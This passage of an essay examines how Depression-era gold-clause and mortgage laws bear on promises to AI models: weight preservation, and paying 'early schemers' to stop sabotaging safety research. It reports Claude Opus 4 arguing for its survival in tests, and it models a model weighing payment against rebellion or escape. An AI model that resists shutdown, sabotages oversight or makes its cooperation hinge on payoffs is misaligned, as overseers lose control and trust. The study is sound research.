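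Kroszner's comparison starts after the devaluation. His results suggest that once the dollar had lost 41 percent of its gold value, many bondholders were better off without the gold clause. They do not show that bondholders were better off than they would have been if Roosevelt had not devalued the dollar.

*Leverage Risk and Investment* (Gomes, Kilic and Plante, 2023) offers better evidence that the threat of extra debt did harm. It uses the accounts of publicly traded industrial companies from 1930 to 1936. Gold clauses covered 97 percent of these companies' bonds by value. While the lawsuits were pending, the average company with such bonds cut its plant and equipment by 2.6 percent a year relative to companies without them. The difference disappeared in 1935 and 1936, after the ruling. The paper estimates that the threat explains about a third of the decline in public companies' capital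 in 1933 and 1934.

These companies also paid more to their shareholders in those two years, so they probably did not stop investing for lack of cash. The likely cause is what economists call debt overhang. If a company may soon owe more than it can pay, the profits from a new factory will go mainly to its bondholders. Its shareholders do better by taking cash out of the company, which leaves less for the bondholders. Gomes and colleagues note that companies may also have been waiting to learn how much they owed, a motive their study could not separate from debt overhang.

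Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that cancelling the gold clauses discouraged business investment. The results of Gomes and colleagues suggest instead that companies held back because they feared the courts would restore the clauses. The results also show that an override can do economic harm while its validity is in doubt, as it was in this case for about twenty months.

### Lending to the government

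The Treasury is a harder test of trust, because it broke its own promise and then immediately asked the public for more money. Edwards and colleagues examined its auctions from 1930 to 1936. Investors offered to buy 5.2 times as much debt as the Treasury was selling before the resolution, and 5.9 times as much afterwards. But the Treasury had also begun selling more long-term bonds, which were popular. After adjusting for this and for the size of each sale, they estimate that demand fell by about 1.8 times the amount on offer. With only 62 auctions, that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The Treasury had no trouble finding buyers, but some of them may have become less keen.

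When gold-clause bonds came due or the Treasury called them, holders could often exchange them for new bonds without the clause. They exchanged about 80 percent by value. For $1.9 billion of Liberty bonds called in October 1933, the share was 91 percent. Edwards and colleagues estimate that losing the clause lowered the share exchanged by about 7 percentage points. Calling the bonds early lowered it by more.

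The paper also compares the yields of similar government bonds with and without the clause. If investors still saw some value in the clause, they would accept a lower yield on the bonds that had it.

| Period | Extra yearly return on $10,000 of bonds without the clause |
|---|---|
| August 1933 to the devaluation | None |
| February to December 1934 | $4.82 |
| January 1935 to the ruling | $8.79 |
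| After the ruling, to May 1935 | $8.43 |

The difference in yield between Treasury bonds with and without gold clauses barely changed when the government won the Gold Clause cases. Edwards and colleagues suggest that some investors still expected a return to gold or a reversal by the Court. But the difference is a poor measure of trust in the government, because an investor who thought the Treasury might break any promise would demand a higher yield on both kinds of bond. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe what the Treasury would have paid to borrow if it had kept its word.

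Foreign bonds suggest a stronger reaction. Before June 1933, dollar bonds that Britain, France and Switzerland had issued and that traded in New York yielded between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points more than similar Treasury bonds. Over the following months they yielded about 2 points less, and at times their yields fell below zero. Edwards and colleagues interpret this as a flight to safer borrowers. But Treasury yields hardly moved, which would be odd if investors were fleeing Treasury bonds. Negative yields are also hard to explain if the bonds paid only paper dollars, since holding cash would have returned more. Some buyers may have hoped to be paid in gold or a stronger currency. Edwards and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because France left the gold standard in 1936, but a buyer in 1933 could not have known that.

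Edwards and colleagues think investors may have regarded the cancellation as an "excusable default", one that circumstances had forced on the government. Research on other countries suggests that lenders punish such defaults less. If this explanation is right, the government would have lost much more trust by breaking the same promise in a prosperous year. Investors may also have failed to notice a loss, since they received every dollar printed on the bond and prices were still low. In that case, the government would have lost more trust if prices had been rising quickly.

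The most direct test would have been to see how much investors would pay for a new gold clause, but Congress banned new gold clauses until 1977. Lenders kept buying bonds that promised only dollars, a promise Congress had not broken.

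## How the cases apply to promises made to AI models

The creditors in the mortgage and gold cases could challenge the laws in court. An AI model cannot sue, own money or sign a contract. A law's effect on a promise made to a model therefore depends first on whether some person or organization can legally make the developer keep that promise.

### What Anthropic has promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), the AI developer Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models the company uses heavily in its own work. When Anthropic retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use, and records any preferences the model expresses about future models. The company did not promise to act on those preferences.

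Anthropic made the promise partly for safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival when it faced replacement, and it misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical way to object. Another reason, which Anthropic called its most speculative, was that models might have interests that matter morally. Storing the weights as promised costs little, while keeping old models running for the public costs much more.

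Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company did more for the model than it had promised. It kept Opus 3 available to paying users. The model had asked in its interview for a way to share its reflections, so staff began posting weekly essays it wrote online. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models.

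*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it wants from its models, repeats the promise to keep model weights but adds an exception that the 2025 announcement lacked. Anthropic will keep the weights "except in extreme cases", such as when the law requires deleting them. A law that merely allowed Anthropic to delete weights would not fit that example, though the wording allows for other extreme cases.

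The constitution also extends the promise slightly, since Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, had pointed out that a promise limited to the company's lifetime would not protect the models if the company shut down. He suggested that Anthropic make sure someone else could take over the weights. A contract with an outside organization to do this would also give it a legal right to receive the weights, which nobody has now.

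### Proposals to pay models for cooperation

*Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) discusses "schemers", models that have goals their developers did not intend and secretly sabotage safety work. An early schemer would be too weak to seize power and would expect a more capable model to replace it, so it might accept payment for revealing its misalignment, reporting security holes or stopping the sabotage.

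The deal would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer donates money to a foundation and earmarks it for the model's interests.
2. The developer trains the model on documents about the deal, so that the model keeps to it in other settings.
3. Most of the money stays invested in escrow until society is stable and people have better tools for judging whether the model kept its side.
4. The model and the foundation's trustees decide how to spend the money on something harmless, such as computing power for the model or a cause it favors.

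The model would then have to trust the foundation more than the developer. Redwood Research concedes that it might be hard to bind the trustees legally, because the law has no established way of doing so, and recommends choosing trustees who care about the task.

Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* relies on individuals instead. Its core idea came from a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The developer signs a separate contract with each of several people the model trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI models work for the developer. In return, the developer agrees to pay that person if the model behaves safely and would use the money acceptably. Each person also makes the model a legally non-binding promise to spend the money as it asks. If the developer refuses to pay, the person can sue and spend any damages in the same way.

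In 2024, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed the more direct solution of letting AI systems make contracts and sue in their own name. Nardo doubts that this is desirable or that it could happen soon enough to help.

### Who could enforce each promise

| Promise | Who could sue if the promisor broke it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to keep weights | Nobody on the model's behalf |
| A developer's contract to pay a foundation | The foundation |
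| The trustees' duty to serve the model's interests | Unclear |
| A developer's contract to pay a trusted person | That person |
| The trusted person's promise to the model | Nobody |

Anthropic's pledge is not a contract, because the model cannot be a party to one, so the Contract Clause does not protect it. A customer who built a product around an old model might sue, claiming to have relied on the pledge, but that lawsuit would be about the customer's loss.

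A contract with a foundation or a trusted person gets the same legal protection as the Blaisdells' mortgage, but in practice it may get less. If AI becomes a heavily regulated industry, judges may say that everyone who signed should have expected new rules. The Supreme Court said this about Kansas gas contracts.

It also matters whether the developer has already handed over the money. A foundation that is still waiting for payment has only a claim against the developer, like the retirees in *King*. A foundation that owns the money in its account is in a stronger position than even the bank in *Radford*, which had only a lien on the farm. Money in escrow falls in between, because the foundation may lose its right to it if the model has broken the deal.

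### Whether a contract can fix today's law in place

A developer might try to protect a promise by writing the current law into a contract. OpenAI claimed to have done this in its agreement with the US Department of War. The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI said publicly that the department would have to follow the current rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons even if they later changed. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had intended the contract to refer to the law at the time of signing.

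Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the language OpenAI had published by early March does not freeze the law. Their best argument is that the contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department drops that requirement, the restriction disappears too. The contract cites a department directive from January 2023, but Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as a description of current policy, not a promise to keep following it.

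They support this reading with *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis, federal regulators promised favorable accounting rules to healthy savings institutions that took over failing ones. Congress abolished those rules in 1989. The contracts required the institutions to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court took this to include later statutes. Congress was free to change the law, but the government could owe damages for breaking its promise.

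Howard and Versweyveld also rely on *Mottley*, in which Congress banned the free railroad passes that a company had promised for life. That case fits less well because the railroad could not issue the passes without breaking the law, whereas the department could keep human control over its weapons even if Congress no longer required it. A clear promise to follow the 2023 standards would limit the department's conduct but not Congress's power to legislate.

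OpenAI could have asked for such a promise in a freezing clause, a term under which only the law in force at signing governs the contract. Howard and Versweyveld found no such clause in the published text and doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government. Their doubts are strongest where Congress orders the department to do what the contract forbids. If a new law only gives the department more freedom, a court would have less reason to release the department from a stricter promise.

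The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's exception for a legal duty to delete weights. Unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, the exception covers whatever the law requires at the time, including under laws not yet passed. A developer cannot prevent such laws by contract, but it can agree on what happens if one passes. For example, it could promise a foundation to challenge a deletion order in court, or to pay a fixed sum if it lost. In *Winstar*, Justice David Souter similarly distinguished a contract that allocates the risk of a change in the law from one that stops the government from making the change.

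### Four possible laws

Legislators may have little sympathy for deals with misaligned AI. A commenter on Nardo's proposal suspected that any major government would find the approach "totally unpalatable".

Suppose that in 2027 a developer agrees to pay a foundation $10 million on January 1, 2030, if a model stops sabotaging safety research. The model stops, and reviewers confirm this in 2029. Later that year, a serious accident involving a different model leads legislators to act. The table lists four hypothetical laws they might pass. No court has ruled on anything like these laws, so the likely results are inferred from the older cases.

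| Law | Test | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state delays the payment by two years | Contract Clause | *Blaisdell* | Upheld |
| A state voids the contract | Contract Clause | The New York City guaranty case, or *Stone v. Mississippi* if the state bans such payments as dangerous | Struck down if the aim is to save developers money, upheld if it is to prevent harm |
| Congress voids the contract | Due process and takings | *Mottley*, with *King* on compensation | Upheld, probably without compensation |
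| A legislature orders the developer to delete the weights | Due process and takings, plus the Contract Clause if a state breaks a contract to keep them | *Stone v. Mississippi*, loosely | Upheld, possibly with compensation for the developer |

**A state delays the payment.** The developer still owes the debt but doesn't have to pay until 2032. If the developer also has to pay 6 percent interest, the foundation loses little. Without interest, $10 million paid in 2032 would be worth about $8.9 million on the original date. Even a delay without interest might survive a court challenge, since the Ninth Circuit refused to block a Los Angeles ordinance that let tenants pay late without interest.

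The state would need a different justification from Minnesota's, because the developer can pay, unlike the Blaisdells. It could argue that investigators need time to check whether the model is safe. Redwood Research would hold most of the money until society is more stable anyway, so a short delay fits the purpose of the deal and would do little harm to a patient model. Repeated extensions would be more harmful. New York kept its mortgage moratorium in place for at least twelve years, though lenders there received interest. If the $10 million arrived twelve years late without interest, it would be worth about $5 million.

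**A state voids the contract.** Cancelling the whole payment is clearly a substantial impairment, so the case would depend on the state's reasons and the law's terms. If legislators wanted to help developers through a bad year, the law would closely resemble New York City's cancellation of personal guaranties, which a trial judge found unconstitutional in 2023. The foundation would bear the whole cost, and a rich developer would get the same relief as a struggling one.

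The state would have a better case if it banned all gifts of money or computing power to AI systems because it considered them dangerous. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1879), which Howard and Versweyveld describe, Mississippi had chartered a lottery company in 1867 and banned lotteries a year later. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban because a state cannot bargain away its power to protect the public. Even Justice Sutherland, who dissented in *Blaisdell*, accepted that a ban on whisky ends a contract to deliver it.

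The foundation could reply that the model has already done its work, so the state could ban new deals and still let the developer pay for the old one. The objection is reasonable, but courts usually leave such choices to the legislature when the contract is between private parties.

**Congress voids the contract.** A federal law that voids a contract needs only a rational purpose, and keeping money away from potentially dangerous AI would qualify. The model's finished work would not help it much, because the Mottleys had also kept their side of the bargain and lost.

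The reason for the ban could affect whether the developer still owes something. If Congress banned only gifts of computing power to models, a developer that had promised computing power might owe the foundation cash instead, as the railroad did in *New York Central v. Gray*. If Congress objected to any payment for a model's benefit, cash would be banned too.

The foundation could ask the government for compensation. If the developer had not yet paid, *King* would be a serious obstacle. If the developer had paid the $10 million and the government then seized it from the foundation, the claim would be strong. But Congress could instead let the foundation keep the money and forbid the trustees to spend it on the model's goals, so the model would get nothing it had bargained for.

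**A legislature orders deletion.** The model has no legal claim to its weights, but the developer owns the copies and could argue that the government had taken its property. That argument would be stronger if the government kept the weights for its own use than if it had them destroyed for safety. If the developer had a contract with an archive to preserve the weights and a state ordered their deletion, the archive could rely on the Contract Clause. The state would invoke its power to protect the public, as Mississippi did when it banned lotteries. The comparison is loose because deletion is permanent, while a lottery company can reopen if the ban ends.

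Deleting the last copy of a model's weights is permanent. By contrast, a court can end a moratorium when the emergency passes, and Congress restored the pensions in *King*. Training a new model on the same data would not reliably reproduce the old one, and compensation would go to the developer, not the model.

A challenge to a deletion order would therefore have to succeed before the model was deleted. The developer or the archive would have to ask a judge for a temporary order blocking the deletion, which usually requires showing that they will probably win. They could propose storing an encrypted copy offline under government control instead. That would address most of the danger of someone running the model, but not the risk of theft. However, the lenient federal test does not require a government to choose the least harmful option.

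### Laws that excuse and laws that forbid

A legislature can override a promise in two ways. It can excuse the promisor, who may then keep the promise or break it without legal consequences, or it can forbid performance, so that even a willing promisor has to stop. The Joint Resolution of 1933 excused the railroads from paying gold value, while the law in *Mottley* forbade the railroad to issue the passes.

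If a state law excused developers from preserving the weights of retired models, Anthropic's pledge to preserve them would not change, because no court could have enforced it anyway. Anthropic would still be free to keep the weights, and its own exception would not apply, since the law would not require deletion. Only a law that forbids keeping the weights would force Anthropic to break its promise.

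A law excusing developers from their promises would matter much more for the foundation's contract. The developer would no longer have to pay the $10 million, so the contract would offer little more security than a pledge. The same is true of Nardo's scheme if the developer still has to hand the money to the trusted person. If that person already has the money, excusing the developer makes no difference, and a legislature would have to forbid the person from spending it.

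It can be hard to tell from outside whether a law forbids a developer to keep its promise or only excuses it for breaking the promise. The Baltimore and Ohio Railroad described the Joint Resolution as a ban, and a developer that wanted to save money might describe an excuse the same way. Anyone assessing the developer's conduct would have to check whether the law penalized keeping the promise or only stopped the foundation from suing.

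A ban also changes who sues whom. If a law excuses an unwilling developer from paying, the foundation can sue the developer and argue that the law is invalid. If a law forbids a willing developer to pay, the foundation and the developer have no dispute with each other, so one of them has to challenge the state. In the nine states covered by the Fourth and Sixth Circuits, they could not use Section 1983 to bring a Contract Clause claim. The developer could pay anyway and raise the clause as a defense if prosecuted, but few companies would take that risk for a model.

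### State laws on AI personhood

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that legislatures in at least nine states have considered or passed laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed theirs between 2022 and 2024. Tennessee passed a law in April 2026 stating that "person" in its code does not include AI, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

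These laws should have little direct effect on the promises described here. Anthropic's pledge does not depend on personhood, and both payment schemes are designed for models that cannot sign contracts. The laws would matter more to Salib and Goldstein's plan. None of the laws has an expiry date, so a legislature would have to repeal or amend them before a model could hold rights under state law.

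Two bills went further by dealing with property. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar an AI system from owning or controlling property. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), any assets "associated with the AI" would legally belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The Ohio House had not voted on the bill by spring 2026, and it was still pending in June. The Missouri House's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* had a similar clause covering financial accounts and digital assets, but Ungovr, a state-law site, reports that the bill died when the 2026 session ended.

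A clause like this could cause trouble for a foundation that holds money for a model's benefit. If a developer had donated $10 million to the foundation, the developer's creditors might argue that the fund was associated with the model and therefore still belonged to the developer. The foundation would answer that it is a legal person and already owns the money, so there is nothing to reassign. The foundation's reading is more natural if the clause is meant only to settle who owns property that an AI system seems to hold, but the broad wording leaves some doubt.

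The Ohio bill would also make it risky to follow Redwood Research's suggestion of giving the model a formal say over spending. The bill would bar an AI system from serving as a director or manager of an organization, or counting as a controller of property. The trustees could still ask the model for its preferences, but they would have to make the final decision themselves. A foundation could invoke the Contract Clause against such a law only if it had signed its agreement and received its money before the law passed.

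### The federal bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that could directly affect model weights. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition could therefore cover a stored model as well as one in use.

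The bill would also cover less capable systems. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading developers already have.

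If that reading is right, the ban on possession would prevent Anthropic from keeping the weights of its most capable models, as it has pledged to do. Anthropic's exception for legally required deletion would probably apply. An older model such as Claude Opus 3 might escape the ban if it had none of the six traits. The ban on funding could also affect the payment schemes, for instance if a foundation paid for computing power to run a banned model. A donation to an unrelated charity that the model had chosen would be harder to classify as funding the model.

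This law would forbid performance of the promise. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases, so a developer could hardly keep the weights as a matter of conscience.

The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. In November, Casar called for a narrower bill against AI systems that build better ones, and he hoped some Republicans would support it. Such a law would let developers keep the weights in storage if it only stopped them from using models to improve AI, but not if it copied the existing bill's ban on possession.

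## How much a model should discount a promise that a law could override

A promise that a law might delay, reduce or cancel is worth less than its face value. A model deciding whether to accept a deal can estimate the discount by listing what a legislature might do, guessing how likely each outcome is, and working out how much of the promise would still be kept in each case. The guesses are rough, but the calculation shows which of them affect the estimate most.

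### A worked example

Take the developer that agrees to pay a foundation $10 million in 2030 if a model stops sabotaging safety research. Assume for now that the model keeps its side and that the developer will pay unless a law intervenes. If V is the value of the promise and P is a probability, then:

Expected value = V × [P(no override) + 0.98 × P(delay) + 0.59 × P(reduction) + 0 × P(cancellation)]

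The 0.59 is the share of the promised gold value that private creditors received after the devaluation. The 0.98 is based on Minnesota's moratorium. At 6 percent a year, a two-year delay without interest reduces a payment's value by about 11 percent. The Blaisdells' monthly payments covered about 83 percent of the charges on their house. If a law made the developer cover the same share of the loss from delay and forgave the rest, the foundation would lose 17 percent of that 11 percent, or about 2 percent of the payment's value.

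Nobody has data on how often legislatures override promises to AI models, so the probabilities below are only illustrations.

| Outcome | Probability | What the foundation gets | Expected value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 80% | $10 million | $8,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-year delay with compensation | 10% | Worth $9.8 million | $980,000 | $20,000 |
| Reduction to 59 percent | 5% | $5.9 million | $295,000 | $205,000 |
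| Cancellation | 5% | Nothing | $0 | $500,000 |
| Total | 100% | | $9,275,000 | $725,000 |

With these numbers, the model should discount the promise by about 7 percent. Cancellation causes more than two-thirds of the loss, although it is half as likely as a delay. The chance of cancellation is the most important one to estimate carefully, because each percentage point of probability that moves from "no override" to cancellation costs $100,000, compared with $41,000 for a reduction and $2,000 for a compensated delay.

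A delayed payment keeps most of its value only if it earns interest. Without interest, a delay as long as New York's would cost the foundation a larger share than the gold creditors lost.

The model also faces risks that have nothing to do with legislatures. *A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* multiplies several probabilities, including the chances that people try to keep the deal, that they succeed, and that they correctly recognize the model's cooperation. A law that excuses the developer makes it less likely to try, and a law that forbids payment stops it from succeeding. If the model sees a 90 percent chance that the developer acts in good faith and the same chance that reviewers judge the work correctly, the $9,275,000 falls to about $7.5 million. Bad faith and mistaken reviewers would then cost more than twice as much as the risk of an override.

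### Why the timing matters

Legislators are most likely to override the promise in an emergency, which may be when the model most needs it. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of an AI emergency before 2030, and that legislators would override the contract in four out of five emergencies and never in calm times. The overall chance of an override is still 20 percent, but once an emergency has begun, the foundation can expect only $7.1 million of its $10 million.

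This matters little for a cash payment to a charity, which is worth about the same to the model in calm years as in an emergency. It matters more for a promise to keep a model's weights. Storage is cheap, so in calm years a developer has little reason to delete them even without a promise. The promise matters mainly when officials or the public want the model deleted.

A promise to keep a model's weights also has fewer possible outcomes between fully kept and fully broken. A law could forbid anyone to run the weights for some years, which would resemble a delay, but the developer either has a copy or does not. Suppose the chance of an emergency is 25 percent and a legislature would order deletion in one emergency out of five. The overall risk of deletion is then 5 percent. If the promise is five times as valuable to the model in an emergency as in calm times, the right discount is 12.5 percent.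 If it is valuable only in an emergency, the discount is 20 percent.

Creditors in the 1930s had the same problem. They lost their gold clauses shortly before a devaluation, and they lost the right to foreclose promptly when borrowers could not pay.

A model should also discount a promise more the longer it has to wait for payment. If the chance of cancellation is 2 percent each year, a promise has a 92 percent chance of surviving for four years but only a 67 percent chance of surviving for twenty. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends considering quick payments that people cannot easily take back. But reviewers may need years to find out whether the model's safety research was any good. The developer could pay part at once and the rest after a review, which would at least shorten the period in which a legislature could cancel the whole payment.

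### Whether models face more risk than the creditors did

| | Mortgages | Gold-clause debt | A payment for a model's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why lawmakers acted, or might act | Families were losing homes and farms | Devaluation would have raised debts by 69 percent | They might fear an AI system with money or computing power |
| Scale | As many as half of urban home mortgages were delinquent | At least $75 billion | Probably small at first |
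| The promisee's political voice | Banks, insurers and individual voters | Bondholders, many of them voters | None, except through people who speak for the model |
| Who could sue | The lender | The bondholder | The foundation or a trusted person |
| What the law did | Delayed foreclosure, in return for payments | Cut the gold value by 41 percent | Unknown |

The small scale of payments to AI models is the best reason to expect less risk that a law would cancel them. The House committee that recommended cancelling gold clauses thought a small number of them would hardly matter. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates that about 10 cents a day for each running copy could be enough to secure a model's cooperation, if its developer had trained it to prefer safe, modest rewards. At that rate, ten million copies would earn $365 million a year. Cancelling those payments would not save the railroads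 or anyone's home. But the paper recommends paying well above the minimum to allow for error. At a hundred times the minimum, the bill would be $36.5 billion a year, which lawmakers would notice.

Property owners might also resist such a law out of self-interest. In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger guive argues that everyone fears being next once the seizure of property becomes normal. The taxonomy of barriers suggests, however, that people could respect human property and still take from AI systems, especially if they think that models have no interests that matter or that little future trade would be lost. The gold cases support this view, since Congress cancelled one kind of clause and lenders kept buying bonds without it. But a foundation is a legal person, so a law that cancelled its contracts might worry other charities and investors more than a law against property held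 by an AI.

The main reason to expect more risk is that the emergency may be about AI. After a serious accident, lawmakers may think that giving a model computing power, unlike repaying a mortgage, is harmful in itself. One commenter on the taxonomy expects any government that takes AI risk seriously to take "an extremely grim view" of people who negotiate with systems they know to be misaligned. The model also cannot vote or challenge such a law in court.

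So an override may be less likely for models than it was for Depression creditors but more severe, and the severity can easily outweigh the lower probability. If the chance of an override were 10 percent and every override cancelled the promise, the model would expect to lose $1 million, compared with $725,000 in the first example, where the chance was 20 percent.

### Larger offers and trustworthy people

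A developer can offset the discount by offering more. With the probabilities in the first table, it would have to promise about $10.8 million for the foundation to expect $10 million. Redwood Research accepts this approach but warns that an implausibly high offer might reduce credibility. A very large payment would give legislators more reason to intervene and the developer more reason to welcome the intervention. Still, for a model that cares only about the average result, a doubled offer is worth more unless doubling it cuts the share the model expects to survive by half or more.

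A cautious model values each additional dollar less than the one before. In an example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, a model can rebel, with a 50 percent chance of success, or cooperate, with a 51 percent chance of being paid. Its satisfaction from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. The model cooperates if the offer is at least about $394. More generally, if p is the chance of payment, the offer must exceed 100 × ln[p ÷ (p − 0.5)] dollars.

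A 5 percent chance that a law cancels the payment lowers a 60 percent chance of payment to 57 percent and raises the necessary offer from about $179 to $210. It lowers a 51 percent chance to about 48 percent, which is below the chance of a successful rebellion, so no offer is large enough. A reduction like the one in the gold cases is much easier to guard against. If the developer promises $1,000 and a law cuts that to $590, the model still gets more than the $394 it needed.

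Promises of small payments are also easier to believe, because they cost the developer little to keep and the developer can build a record of keeping them. But a record of paying in ordinary years is weak evidence that the developer would pay in an emergency. The US government had a long record of honoring gold clauses before Congress voided them in 1933.

Cleo Nardo, who proposed contracts with people the model trusts, came to expect that most of the credibility would come from particular people's tendency to keep promises rather than from the legal device, according to a comment on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*. That tendency helps if a law excuses payment without forbidding it. If all the reductions in the first table and three of the five points of cancellation come from laws of that kind, and the developer has a 90 percent chance of paying in full anyway, the expected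 loss falls from $725,000 to about $270,000. Most of the remaining loss comes from laws that forbid payment, which an honest and law-abiding promisor would obey.

A 90 percent chance may be too high for a company, since the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad did not pay Norman in full even though it was free to.

Another commenter on Nardo's proposal objected that courts are too slow, because an AI takeover could happen before a judge settled the dispute. The commenter suggested leaving disputes to a future AI system that people have good reason to trust. This arrangement would not stop a legislature from cancelling a payment now, though it might lead to repayment later, as when Congress restored the pensions in *King*.

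### Whether developers should make these promises

Some critics oppose making such promises to models at all. In a comment on Nardo's proposal, Stephen Fowler argued that it is against humanity's interests for prominent researchers to believe they owe something to a non-human entity. He feared that a manipulative system could exploit this belief, and that individual researchers would start negotiating on their own. A commenter on the taxonomy said that technology companies have no political or moral authority to bargain on behalf of a government or humanity. The taxonomy's author agreed, and would be happy for governments to do the bargaining if they took the risk seriously.

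The usual reply is that making no credible promise may be worse. Another commenter on Nardo's proposal compared a credible promise to a safety valve, because a model with nothing to gain from cooperating is more likely to resort to sabotage or try to escape. This is a good argument for modest payments, but a weaker one for promises that would give a model lasting influence over people who never agreed to them.

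A legislature's power to override these promises partly answers the critics' objection. A developer that promises a model $10 million binds itself, but the public can still stop the payment through its legislature if circumstances change. A promise that no legislature could override would be worth more to the model but much harder to defend, since a private company would have put a possibly dangerous arrangement beyond democratic control. Legislatures can also make mistakes, especially in a panic. Because deletion is permanent, developers have a stronger case for contesting a deletion order in court than for contesting a pause in payments.

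Developers and legislators may be able to agree to delay payments instead of cancelling them. A developer could write into the contract that payments stop during a declared AI emergency and resume afterwards with interest. Officials who wanted time to investigate would then have an easy alternative to cancelling the deal, though legislators could still ignore the clause. If the clause turned four of the five percentage points of cancellation risk into delay, it would add $392,000 to the promise's expected value.

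### What honesty requires of the developer

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden argues that developers should not deceive models about deals, because people control so much of what a model sees and remembers. A model may have to rely on its developer to tell it about a ruling like *Mottley*, which Norman could hire a lawyer to look up.

Finnveden also proposes that companies choose a string of text and never lie to a model when it is present. A third proposal is to compensate models that harm their own interests by helping people. The compensation would need a cap, since a company could not hand over most of the world's future resources to a model that had given up a good chance of taking over. Finnveden thinks developers should be honest about such limits. A law that overrides the promise also limits what a company can deliver, so by the same reasoning the developer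 should disclose it before the model agrees.

Researchers once offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment. They kept their main commitments, but their prompt contained false statements about Anthropic's training. For future experiments, Finnveden suggests telling the model that not everything it has heard is accurate, but that "these specific commitments will be upheld". That wording works for a small payment the researchers can make at once, but it claims too much for a payment due in 2030, because the developer does not control the legislature.

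An honest developer would say that a law could delay, reduce or cancel the payment. It would also say what it plans to do in each case, including whether it will pay in full if a law excuses it from paying but doesn't forbid payment. If it knows of a relevant proposed law, it should mention it. A developer that promised in late 2026 to keep a powerful model's weights would have to mention the bill to ban superintelligence, even if it thought the bill unlikely to pass.

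Such a warning might make some models less willing to cooperate. But a capable model has probably learned about cases like *Norman* in training, so an unconditional promise would give it a reason to doubt the rest of the offer. If a legislature changes the law after the deal begins, the developer should also tell the model before asking for more work. Minnesota's lenders could charge more for new loans once they knew about the moratorium, and a model can adjust its terms in the same way only if someone tells it about the change.
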